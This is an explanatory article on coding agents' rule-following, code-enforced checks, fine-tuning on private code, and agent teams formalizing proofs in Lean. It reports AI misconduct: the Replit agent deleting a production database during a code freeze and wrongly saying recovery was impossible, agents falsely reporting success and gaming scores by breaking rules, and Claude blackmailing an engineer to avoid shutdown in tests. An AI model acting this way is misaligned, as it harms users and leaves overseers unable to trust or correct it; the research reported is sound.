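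Switching harnesses gives firmer evidence, because everything else stays the same. GPT-5.4-Mini followed 60.1% of individual rules in OpenCode but only 32.4% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in Cline (51.2%) than in OpenCode (40.7%). The harness therefore affects rule-following far more than the 6.9% label suggests, since a different prompt or set of tools can change whether the model acts on a rule at all. Models differ just as much within OpenCode, from 35.7% of rules followed for Qwen-3.5-Flash to 68.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both the harness and training contribute, and how much each matters depends on the model.

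Agents most often followed rules about dependencies (72.4% on average), security (68.7%) and the scope of changes (66.6%), which they can often satisfy by doing less. They least often followed rules about reporting what they had done (41.0%) and workflow (50.1%). When a rule required two steps in a certain order, they complied only 46.7% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the judge was least reliable on questions of order and sometimes passed agents that had done both steps in the wrong order. Agents followed testing rules less often than code-level rules. Voria and colleagues found the same pattern in the commits they studied, which makes the result more credible because the two methods have little in common.

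The rules barely affected whether agents completed the task itself. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 45.3% of tasks without them and 43.6% with them. At least 24.6% of all tasks ended with working code that failed one or more checks, and a benchmark that only runs tests would have counted them all as successes.

### Whether context files help, and what they cost

More than 60,000 public repositories now have a context file. Agent developers recommend these files partly to improve results, and most coding agents have a command that generates one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help agents complete tasks.

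The study used two sets of Python tasks: 300 from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no context files of their own, and 138 new tasks built from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such files. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. Each model attempted every task once per condition.

| Context file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
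| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a model, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

None of the three changes in success rate is statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than the models' files on the same tasks (p = 0.038).

The cost rose because agents followed the context files. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When a context file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that difference is because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it, but agents also used the tools named in a context file more when they had the file than when they did the same tasks without it.

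Most of the context files included an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents reach the right files any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini was slower with them. It ran commands to find and read the context file, sometimes several times, although the harness had already put the text in its input.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that an agent couldn't get from the existing documentation, such as unusual conventions. Their evaluation can't measure how valuable those instructions are, because it counts a patch as a success if the tests pass, even if the patch breaks the project's conventions. All the tasks were in Python, which models handle well, so a context file might help more with a company's in-house language.

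Rules files don't always increase running time or token use, either. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues that linked an AGENTS.md file to a 28.6% shorter running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. A file that gives the correct build command can save an agent several failed attempts, while one that requires a full test run after every edit adds work.

### How models learn to follow instructions

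A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably follow instructions. It might continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training text. Developers therefore train it further in two stages. They first train it on many instructions paired with good responses, adjusting its weights to make those responses more likely. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses to an instruction, and each response is scored. The scores can come from people, another model or an automatic check. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

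Both stages change probabilities without adding a component that stores the rules and checks every action against them. A rule in a context file is more input text, so it can only change how likely each next token is.

A small calculation shows why old habits matter. Suppose a project requires the package manager pnpm, but without that rule a model would choose the more common npm 90% of the time. The odds in favour of npm are 9 to 1. Suppose the rule divides those odds by *e*⁵, or about 148. The model then picks npm with probability

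9 / (9 + 148) = 5.7%.

If the model had started with no preference, the same rule would have left a 0.7% chance of choosing npm. Over 20 independent choices, the chance of using npm at least once is 69% with the initial preference and 13% without it. In practice, one npm command in the history makes another more likely, so the choices are not independent.

Better training can strengthen the rule's effect and make the probability of breaking it tiny, but not zero, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee compliance either, since the wrong token can still score highest.

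*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks in business software, with a list of company policies. One policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled them separately. Another allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent wrote code that searched the vendors' names for words such as "American" and "Northern", although the database had a country field. The agents reported success in nearly every case.

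Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code causes this overconfidence. Crashes and failing tests give a model constant feedback, but breaking a policy produces no error message, so the model may learn to treat code that runs as finished. They didn't test this by training a model differently. Rewarding results alone could make the problem worse when breaking a rule improves the score, as it did in the flight-delay experiment, where the seven highest scores came from runs that broke the rules about data.

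### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

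The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. That explanation is generated text like the rest of its output, so it is poor evidence of what caused the agent to run the command. Lemkin's public posts don't include the model's full input, so they don't show whether the instruction was still in it when the agent ran the command.

The deletion was possible because the agent had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not change anything. Neither measure depends on the model obeying an instruction. An agent without access to the production database, for example, can't delete it even if it ignores what it was told.

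*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) mentions more recent reports of agents that deleted production databases and their backups within seconds.

### Rules enforced in code

Permissions are one of several ways to enforce a rule without relying on the model to follow it. A linter can reject code that breaks a style rule, a test can reject code that behaves wrongly, and a hook can stop a command before it runs. But someone has to write these checks, and most context files contain only prose.

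In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) built a system that converts prose rules into checks. A language model first rewrites each rule to make sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests. Claude Code then writes a check in one of four forms.

| Type of rule | Example | How the check works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | Never run `npm run compile` | A wrapper intercepts the command and blocks it |
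| Code patterns | Prefer `async/await` to `then` calls | A program parses the code and reports the line |
| Structure | Put files only in certain subfolders | A program checks file paths and imports |
| Design | Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model reviews the change and can only warn |

When a check fails, the agent sees which rule it broke and where, so it can correct the problem. The wrapper is a substitute `npm` program that the computer finds before the real one. An agent that called the real program by its full path would avoid the check. Sharma intends the system for well-meaning agents that make mistakes and does not present it as a security barrier.

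Sharma tested it on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using OpenCode with GPT-5.2. A model wrote the context files from each project's existing documentation and settings. In one condition the agent had only its project's context file. In the other two it also received up to five rounds of feedback, either from a second model that reviewed its patch against the rules or from the checks.

| Condition | Patches with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
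| --- | --- | --- |
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Feedback from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Feedback from the checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column favours the checks because they were also used to score the patches. An agent that had just corrected everything they reported was bound to score well. Reviewers judged 83% of 384 violations that the checks had found in the existing code to be genuine, so some of the feedback was wrong. When the second model reviewed the final patches, it approved 30% of those made with the checks and 29% of those made with the file alone. It may have checked for different things, but its results provide no independent evidence of better compliance.

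The number of solved tasks comes from the benchmark's own tests, so it doesn't have this problem. The agent solved 13 more tasks with the checks than with the file alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031), although each condition ran only once. At the least, enforcing the rules did not stop the agent from fixing bugs.

Patches made with the checks contained no violations of command or structure rules. The violations that remained all involved code patterns, which the agent received a report on but could run out of rounds before fixing completely. Blocking enforces a rule more firmly than feedback does because a blocked command can't run.

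Better tools may also help agents avoid changes that nobody asked for. Do and colleagues asked agents to write a function whose description was already in the file. OpenHands with GPT-5 altered the description in 59% of these tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2%. Adding special-purpose tools and written guidelines cut unwanted behaviour across the benchmark by 32% for OpenHands and 52% for smolagents, another open-source agent. Do and colleagues argue that agents need different tools because better prompts won't solve the problem, but they combined the tools with the guidelines, so the overall reductions don't show how much the tools contributed.

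### Rules that a program can't check

Some rules are too vague to convert. Sharma's system interprets unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" also blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if one old subfolder needs npm. Someone then has to add an exception, and a legacy codebase with parts from different decades could need many of them.

Other rules are clear, but checking them requires judgement. A program can confirm that a commit includes a new test, but can't easily tell whether the test would have caught the bug. It can check that the agent ran something before its first edit, but not that the agent understood the result. Checking whether a final report is honest is even harder. A language model can review these things, but its judgement is also a trained tendency and can work poorly as feedback, as it did with Sharma's second model.

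Security rules were among the hardest for Voria and colleagues to turn into scripts, with a success rate of 48.5% compared with 62.9% overall. A company would especially want to enforce these rules. A larger model might do better than the small one the researchers used, but a person would still need to read each script before relying on it.

Rules about process are often easier to enforce than to verify afterwards. Voria and colleagues couldn't tell from a commit whether an agent had run the linter, but a harness can run the linter itself before every commit and reject the commit if the linter reports an error.

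None of these methods covers unwritten rules. A test that compares a few invoices with their known totals would protect the odd rounding in the invoice routine, but only if somebody on the team still knows the rounding is deliberate.

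## Training a model on a private codebase

Rules in a context file affect a model only while they are in its input. A company can instead fine-tune a model on its own code, which means continuing its training so that its weights change. Developers often complain that models are rigid under this kind of training, a complaint that covers three separate problems. First, a model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, so it may still use the old name of a file that someone renamed last week. Second, training on new material can erase skills the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Third, a model may learn its training examples well and still fail to apply them to a new situation.

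### Learning an unfamiliar framework

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn software frameworks that were missing from their training data. Most of the 11 frameworks appeared on GitHub after March 2024. Each comes with its documentation, source code and examples, which average 77,000 lines. In the main task, the model has to write 131 functions from projects built on these frameworks, given each function's description and signature (its name and parameters). The code for a function must pass every test. A separate set of 107 multiple-choice questions tests knowledge of frameworks for robotics and for Huawei's Ascend chips.

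Jiang and colleagues compared ways of teaching the material to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model whose training data ends in February 2024. They trained it on the raw text of each framework, either changing all its weights or training only a small adapter attached to it. They also tried retrieval, which leaves the weights alone and adds the five most relevant pieces of code to the input.

| Method | Functions solved | Questions answered correctly |
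| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on raw text | 6.5% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter on raw text | 6.5% | 26.7% |
| Retrieval by keyword | 7.4% | 30.3% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 8.8% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of requirement and code | 8.9% | not reported |

The function scores give four domains equal weight, although the published percentages imply that one has only eight tasks and another has more than 50. By a rough count, the original model and both models trained on raw text each solved about eight of the 131 functions. Keyword retrieval solved about ten, and training on pairs solved about 13. The apparent loss from fine-tuning and most of the gains are therefore too small to mean anything.

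The improvement on the multiple-choice questions is clearer. Training on the raw text put some facts about the frameworks into the weights, but the model still couldn't write working code that used those frameworks. About a third of its errors involved calling functions that don't exist or passing the wrong arguments. In one case it invented several plausible names, such as `compute_low_var_kl_divergence`, for a class it had never seen.

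Fine-tuned models also did worse on larger frameworks, while framework size didn't affect retrieval. Larger frameworks may be harder to learn for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the extra text caused the worse results.

### Agents that read the documentation

Jiang and colleagues then gave coding agents the framework material, the rest of the project and the ability to run code.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
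| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, without the material | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| OpenHands | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| SWE-agent | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude Code | not tested | 34.2% |

Claude Code did best by a wide margin, with an overall score of 34.2%. In one domain, frameworks for building document-search systems, it solved five of the eight tasks (62.5%), while every model working alone solved none. Counting all 131 tasks equally lowers Claude Code's overall score to about 28%.

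These results don't show that reading documentation beats fine-tuning in general. The fine-tuning experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, while Claude Code used a much stronger commercial model with no fine-tuning on the frameworks. Claude Code also used about 620,000 tokens per function, compared with 1,760 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Its advantage came from the combination of documentation, search tools, the surrounding project and the chance to test and correct its code. Testing an agent with the same tools but no documentation would show how much the documentation contributed.

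The agents running on Qwen did slightly worse than Qwen by itself, so access alone was not enough. Qwen had not been trained to work as an agent, and the agents lost track of the task and repeated the same tool calls.

Even a capable agent fails most of these tasks when given the source code that the correct solution calls. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, ran OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same 131 functions, and it solved 19.1%. When they gave it the source code of everything that the correct solution calls, it still solved only about 23%. In one failure, the agent had to set up a document-search engine, and its code ran without errors but failed every test. The project wraps each user's query in a template before converting it to numbers for searching, so the stored documents need the same template, but this requirement appears nowhere in the project's comments or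 documentation.

*PRAXIS* looks for such conventions by hiding the bodies of existing functions, having the agent rewrite them, and comparing the behaviour of the two versions. A model turns the differences into short notes, and the harness shows each note when the agent opens related code. Without changing any weights, these notes raised the success rate from 19.1% to 32.1% with DeepSeek and from 16.0% to 42.8% with GPT-5.5. The gain with Qwen3.6-Plus was only 1.5 points.

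Much of the benefit seems to come from writing the conventions down and showing them to the agent at the right moment. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the practice and had a model write the notes directly from the source code, the DeepSeek agent still solved 27.5% of the tasks. Their claim that agents can't discover this knowledge by reading code therefore seems too absolute.

### Keeping a trained model up to date

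A codebase keeps changing after a company has trained a model on it. In *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh*, Sharma, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to handle these changes. They trained models to answer a developer's question by listing the files to open, without searching the project. When the project changed, they either retrained the model in full on the new version, trained the old model further on examples drawn from the changes, or left its weights alone and listed the changes in the prompt.

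The results for Poetry, a tool for managing Python packages, come from 100 questions about unchanged files and 100 about changed ones.

| Model | Unchanged files | Changed files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the old version | 54% | 30% |
| Retrained in full on the new version | 50% | 35% |
| Trained further on the changes | 53% | 36% |
| Changes listed in the prompt | 34% | 42% |

With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the first three rows are hard to tell apart. Listing the changes gave the best result on changed files but lowered accuracy on unchanged files by 20 points. The pattern was stronger in the data library pandas. Over the shortest period that Sharma and colleagues tested, a list of changes raised accuracy on changed files from 30% to 83% but lowered it on unchanged files from 42% to 31%. No version of further training raised accuracy on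 changed files above 30%.

The weights did not change, so that loss was not forgetting, although it looks like it. The prompt included an instruction to prefer recent changes, and the list filled the input with file names that resembled possible answers. A company that sees old skills decline after an update should therefore check the prompt as well as the training.

Full retraining did better than further training in the web framework Flask, reaching 58% on changed files compared with 52%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that full retraining sets the upper limit when accuracy on new code matters most. The pandas results don't fit that conclusion, because a list in the prompt did far better than any trained model. However, Sharma and colleagues did not report a full retraining for pandas.

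They also built a test for outdated names, the Forgetting Probe, with 100 questions whose original answer was a file that Poetry's developers had renamed or deleted. The model with further training gave the old file name 78 times and never gave the new one. The other 22 answers matched neither. The further training used only files that developers had edited or added, so no example taught the model that a file had moved, and it kept the outdated association. An agent that can list a folder would see that the old file is gone, so this error does the most damage when a model answers from memory.

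In *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension*, Wolf, Rani and Gall (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions whose answers had changed along with the code. They followed 12 Python projects through ten periods of their history and had a language model write questions about each change. If a function gained a new required argument, for example, one question would be how to call it. The training made the new answer more likely and the outdated one less likely. It also repeated some facts that were still true about the same files, a method called replay.

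| Training | Changed facts | Facts still true | Neighbouring facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New answers only | 71.0% | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| New answers against outdated ones | 95.4% | 27.7% | 29.4% |
| The same, with replay | 85.0% | 63.3% | 46.1% |

The neighbouring facts are about nearby code that the change did not affect, and the updates for each period did not train the model on them. Contrasting new and old answers almost eliminated errors on changed facts but did not improve results on the other facts. Replay more than doubled accuracy on facts that were still true, but lowered it by 10 points on changed facts. Replay may have taught the model some still-true facts as well as preserving those it already knew, because the original model scored only 39% on such facts in a smaller comparison. A language model also graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human reviewers 90%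 of the time.

### How new training overwrites old skills

Replay works because of how training changes weights, which a model with two inputs and two weights can illustrate. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, and the model has already learned to give 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Now it has to learn to give 3 for (1, 0), where it currently gives 1.

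Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. The second input is 0, so the second weight has no effect on the error, and training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The new example is now correct, but the old inputs (1, 1) give 4.

Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, giving 3 for the new one and 2 for the old one. Training on both examples together finds these weights, but training on the new example alone doesn't, because it reduces only the error on that example. A large model has billions of weights, but each still contributes to many skills, so a company that trains it only on internal code can also make it worse at what it learned before.

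*On-Policy Distillation* describes a realistic case in which Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents and measured how well the model knew them and how well it followed instructions. The company didn't have the data Qwen's developers had used, so for replay it had Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat prompts and mixed those answers into the training data.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
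| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% replay | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training Qwen3-8B on documents alone reduced its ability to follow instructions by almost half, which would be a serious problem for a coding agent that must follow project rules. Replay prevented most of the damage but left less room for the documents. It protected the model's skills better when the replayed answers came from Qwen3-8B itself than when they came from the larger Qwen3-32B.

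In the last stage, distillation, the newly trained model writes answers and a second model scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. In Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the second model is a copy of the first from before it was trained on the documents. Distillation restores the behaviour that this training erased and keeps the new knowledge. Accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%, although the older copy had never seen them. Perhaps the model had learned some of those facts but answered the questions badly until its ability to follow instructions returned.

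### Adapters and reinforcement learning

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common design, a weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, and training changes only the narrow matrices *B* and *A*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of width 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limit makes it harder for training to disturb the whole model at once, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

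While the adapter is active, it changes the model's output on every input, so forgetting can still occur. Sharma and colleagues used adapters throughout, and in one Flask run accuracy on old questions fell from 48% to 12.5%. It is unclear how much the mix of old and new data affects this loss. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the mix is decisive, because that run used equal amounts of each and runs with more old data avoided the loss. But elsewhere in their study, training on new data alone caused no such collapse. In Poetry, accuracy on old questions was lower in runs with more old data, though those runs also trained for longer. Adapters may also learn less than full fine-tuning. In *KOCO-BENCH*, the adapter added 7 points on the multiple-choice questions and full fine-tuning added 10.

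Reinforcement learning reduces forgetting in a different way. It strengthens the model's own successful answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers that somebody else wrote. Suppose two versions of a function would both pass the tests, and the original model writes version A 30% of the time and version B 1% of the time. If a company's examples all use version B, fine-tuning pushes that 1% towards 100%. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens version A, because the model already writes it more often.

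KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, is a standard measure of such a change. If a model ends up always giving an answer that it originally gave with probability *q*, its divergence from the original model is ln(1/*q*), which is 1.2 for version A and 4.6 for version B. Both models now pass the tests, but the second has changed much more.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. To find out why reinforcement learning causes less divergence, the paper compared four training methods on science questions. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on answers prepared in advance. One method of each kind also used wrong answers as examples to avoid. The methods that trained on the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the others with much less divergence, whether or not they used wrong answers.

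This surprised researchers because the mathematics seemed to predict that fine-tuning would forget less. The objective in reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on one good answer, while fine-tuning spreads it across all the answers in its data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reproduced both the expected and the surprising result with simple bell curves. When the original distribution had a single peak, fine-tuning could forget less, as expected. With several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model with many skills, reinforcement learning could shift one peak without disturbing the others.

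Fine-tuning can weaken skills unrelated to the new task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the models moved further from their starting point, although they fell less for larger models.

Reinforcement learning on private code has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026) reports this problem with legacy interfaces that exist in only one company. Feng and Vaid work for Applied Compute, which builds custom models, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. In *KOCO-BENCH*, seven models each made ten attempts at the eight document-search tasks, and none of the attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning could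 start on those tasks only after something else, such as access to the documentation, had produced a first success.

### Two ways to train on pull requests

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* that training on similar amounts of new code can have opposite effects on a model's existing skills, which suggests that learning doesn't inevitably cause forgetting. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, usually with a description of its purpose. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on public pull requests in two forms and tracked its score on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems that have little to do with editing large projects.

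In one version, the changes were standard diffs, which identify the edited lines by number. In the other, each change consisted of the old lines to find and the new lines to replace them. Zhu and colleagues applied each search-and-replace edit to the original file and kept the edit only if the result exactly matched the developers' final file.

| Training data | Tokens | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | SWE-bench Verified |
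| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard diffs | 17.4 billion | 54.1% | 47.6% | 20.4% |
| Verified search-and-replace edits | 17.7 billion | 54.1% | 59.8% | 30.6% |

Both models were scored on SWE-bench Verified after the same further stage of training on bug fixes. With that stage alone, the model scored 17.6%. The search-and-replace version therefore improved both the new skill and the old one. Its score on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, also rose from 29.0% to 32.6%.

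Zhu and colleagues suggest that fragile line numbers and unchecked context in the diffs harmed the model's reasoning, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause because the two datasets differed in other ways. The search-and-replace dataset left out configuration files that the diff dataset kept, and it added the original bug reports. In a separate test on Python data with those differences removed, switching back to diffs lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 27.8% to 24.4%. Zhu and colleagues didn't report a HumanEval score for that test, so it isn't known how much of the forgetting came from the format.

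The result still shows that forgetting is not inevitable, since the same model learned from about the same amount of new material without forgetting. The two-weight example also had a solution that kept the old answer. These models compute with shared weights, so every update puts old skills at some risk, but the training data and method largely determine the damage. A private codebase is a harder case. Two million public pull requests in 12 languages have much in common with the code the model had already learned, so training on them also works as a kind of replay. One company's code in an unusual in-house language would provide much less replay.

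### Examples that teach only themselves

A model can keep all its old skills and still learn too narrowly. The most detailed evidence comes from training on ethics rather than code. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Across three such tests, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

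The Anthropic researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the responses so that the assistant also explained its values and reasons, it fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

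Kutasov and colleagues then tried quite different material: conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on them also did best in the audit. The quality of the advice was essential. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs also generalised, cutting the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

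A coding team could make the same mistake by training a model on 10,000 past bug fixes and testing it on similar ones. The model might learn to add a missing null check wherever a certain pattern appears, without learning why the value can be missing. Training on explanations of the design might help more with a new module, but this is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues did not test code.

They did find that documents taught Claude facts about its constitution better than conversations did, and they suggest that a model learns how to use what it knows mainly from conversations. Similarly, in *KOCO-BENCH*, training on raw documentation improved the answers to factual questions but not the code. Training on pairs of requirement and code raised the number of solved functions in one domain, frameworks for building agents, from about two to seven out of 52. A gain of five functions is weak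 evidence, but it suggests that a company should train on worked examples as well as its documentation.

### When fine-tuning is worth its cost

Fine-tuning makes most sense for stable patterns that recur in thousands of tasks, such as an in-house programming language or a style of error handling. Search or saved notes work better for facts that change every week, such as file names, and notes are easier to correct than a fine-tuned model.

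Style also seems easier to teach than correctness. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained five small open models to prefer better code over worse. For models that already followed instructions, the average relative gain was 10.6% on qualities such as readability and style, and 4.9% on whether the code worked. Only about half of the results improved, so a company would need to test each model before using it.

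Privacy can also be a good reason to train a model. A company that can't send its code to an outside provider may have to use a small model on its own machines, and Thinking Machines points out that small models with the right training often outperform larger general ones within a narrow field. Small models are also cheaper to run. If one could do in 2,000 tokens what takes Claude Code 620,000, the saving would soon pay for the training, but so far the small models in *KOCO-BENCH* can't do that work.

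Updating a model can take little computing. Wolf and colleagues trained theirs through all ten periods in 2.8 hours, using 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Teaching a general skill takes much more. The full version of the pull-request training ran on 32 high-end graphics chips for about 300 hours. The resulting model solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary harness solves about 80% of the same tasks. Unless privacy or volume rules it out, using a better general model is usually the cheaper way to get general skill.

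Preparing and checking the data may cost more than the computing. The team has to produce correct examples, hold back a set of old tasks to detect forgetting, and write a few tasks unlike the training data to test whether the model generalizes. It has to repeat this work whenever it changes base models. Before paying for any of this, a team can give a strong agent the relevant documentation and a few worked examples in its input and see which failures remain.

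## Very large projects that agents have completed

In 2026, teams of agents finished two mathematics projects that each had tens of thousands of dependent steps. The projects were computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups. By the formula *p*ⁿ, no agent that sometimes gets a step wrong should be able to finish a project that long. Together the proofs contain 56 million lines of code, about 40 times as many as Kubernetes.

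The agents wrote both proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. A gap in the argument therefore shows up much like a compile error in ordinary software.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on many earlier results, and mathematicians expected that translating it into Lean would take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to translate it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed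 the translation in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the Lean proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

At ten tokens a line, the proof would fill a million-token context window 130 times, so no agent could see more than a small part of it at once. The early attempts failed for this sort of reason, with agents making some progress, then losing track of the project's state and no longer working together effectively.

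The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng, who is also a researcher at Anthropic, directed the work. Prove2Me divides the work into cards, each of which holds one theorem statement and, once an agent has found it, the proof. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones, which become new cards, and prove that the original follows from them. Any agent can query the resulting graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on.

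The average card is about 440 lines, or 4,400 tokens. To prove it, an agent needs the statements of the theorems it uses but not their proofs, because any valid proof will do. A new session could also use the graph to look up what the team had proved and what was left. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests why this arrangement works. Agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

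Lean can reject a bad proof, but it doesn't check whether an unproved statement is true, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. The reviewers made mistakes too. On the last day, one of them approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued in words. Two days earlier, agents had found a false statement at 10:10 am, corrected it, and completed that branch of the proof by 12:54 pm.

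Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved at 10 pm on 17 August. But the platform checks each card separately, so two cards that relied on each other could both pass. The team had planned a recheck to catch this. It recompiled the whole proof outside the platform and looked for circular reasoning and hidden assumptions. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

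People wrote no mathematics for the project, and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. They occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents built on a great deal of earlier human work, including a simplified account of Wiles's argument, Mathlib, and 106 files that they adapted from two existing Lean projects.

Three months later, a different team, of 1,000 agents, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. The second team used a third as many output tokens as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long.

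The harness may have caused the early failures, but the two runs don't establish that a newer model no longer needs the special platform. The new team also received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so somebody had already done much of the planning. Giving the new model only the final statement, or giving the old model the same 60 statements and the same database, would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

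### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to turn the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers, and the classification lists them all as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

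People did more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. The staff first mapped out 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Agents claimed tasks through GitHub Issues, a public to-do list attached to the code, and added their results to a shared repository. Some split up theorems, some searched for existing results, and others wrote proofs or reviewed statements.

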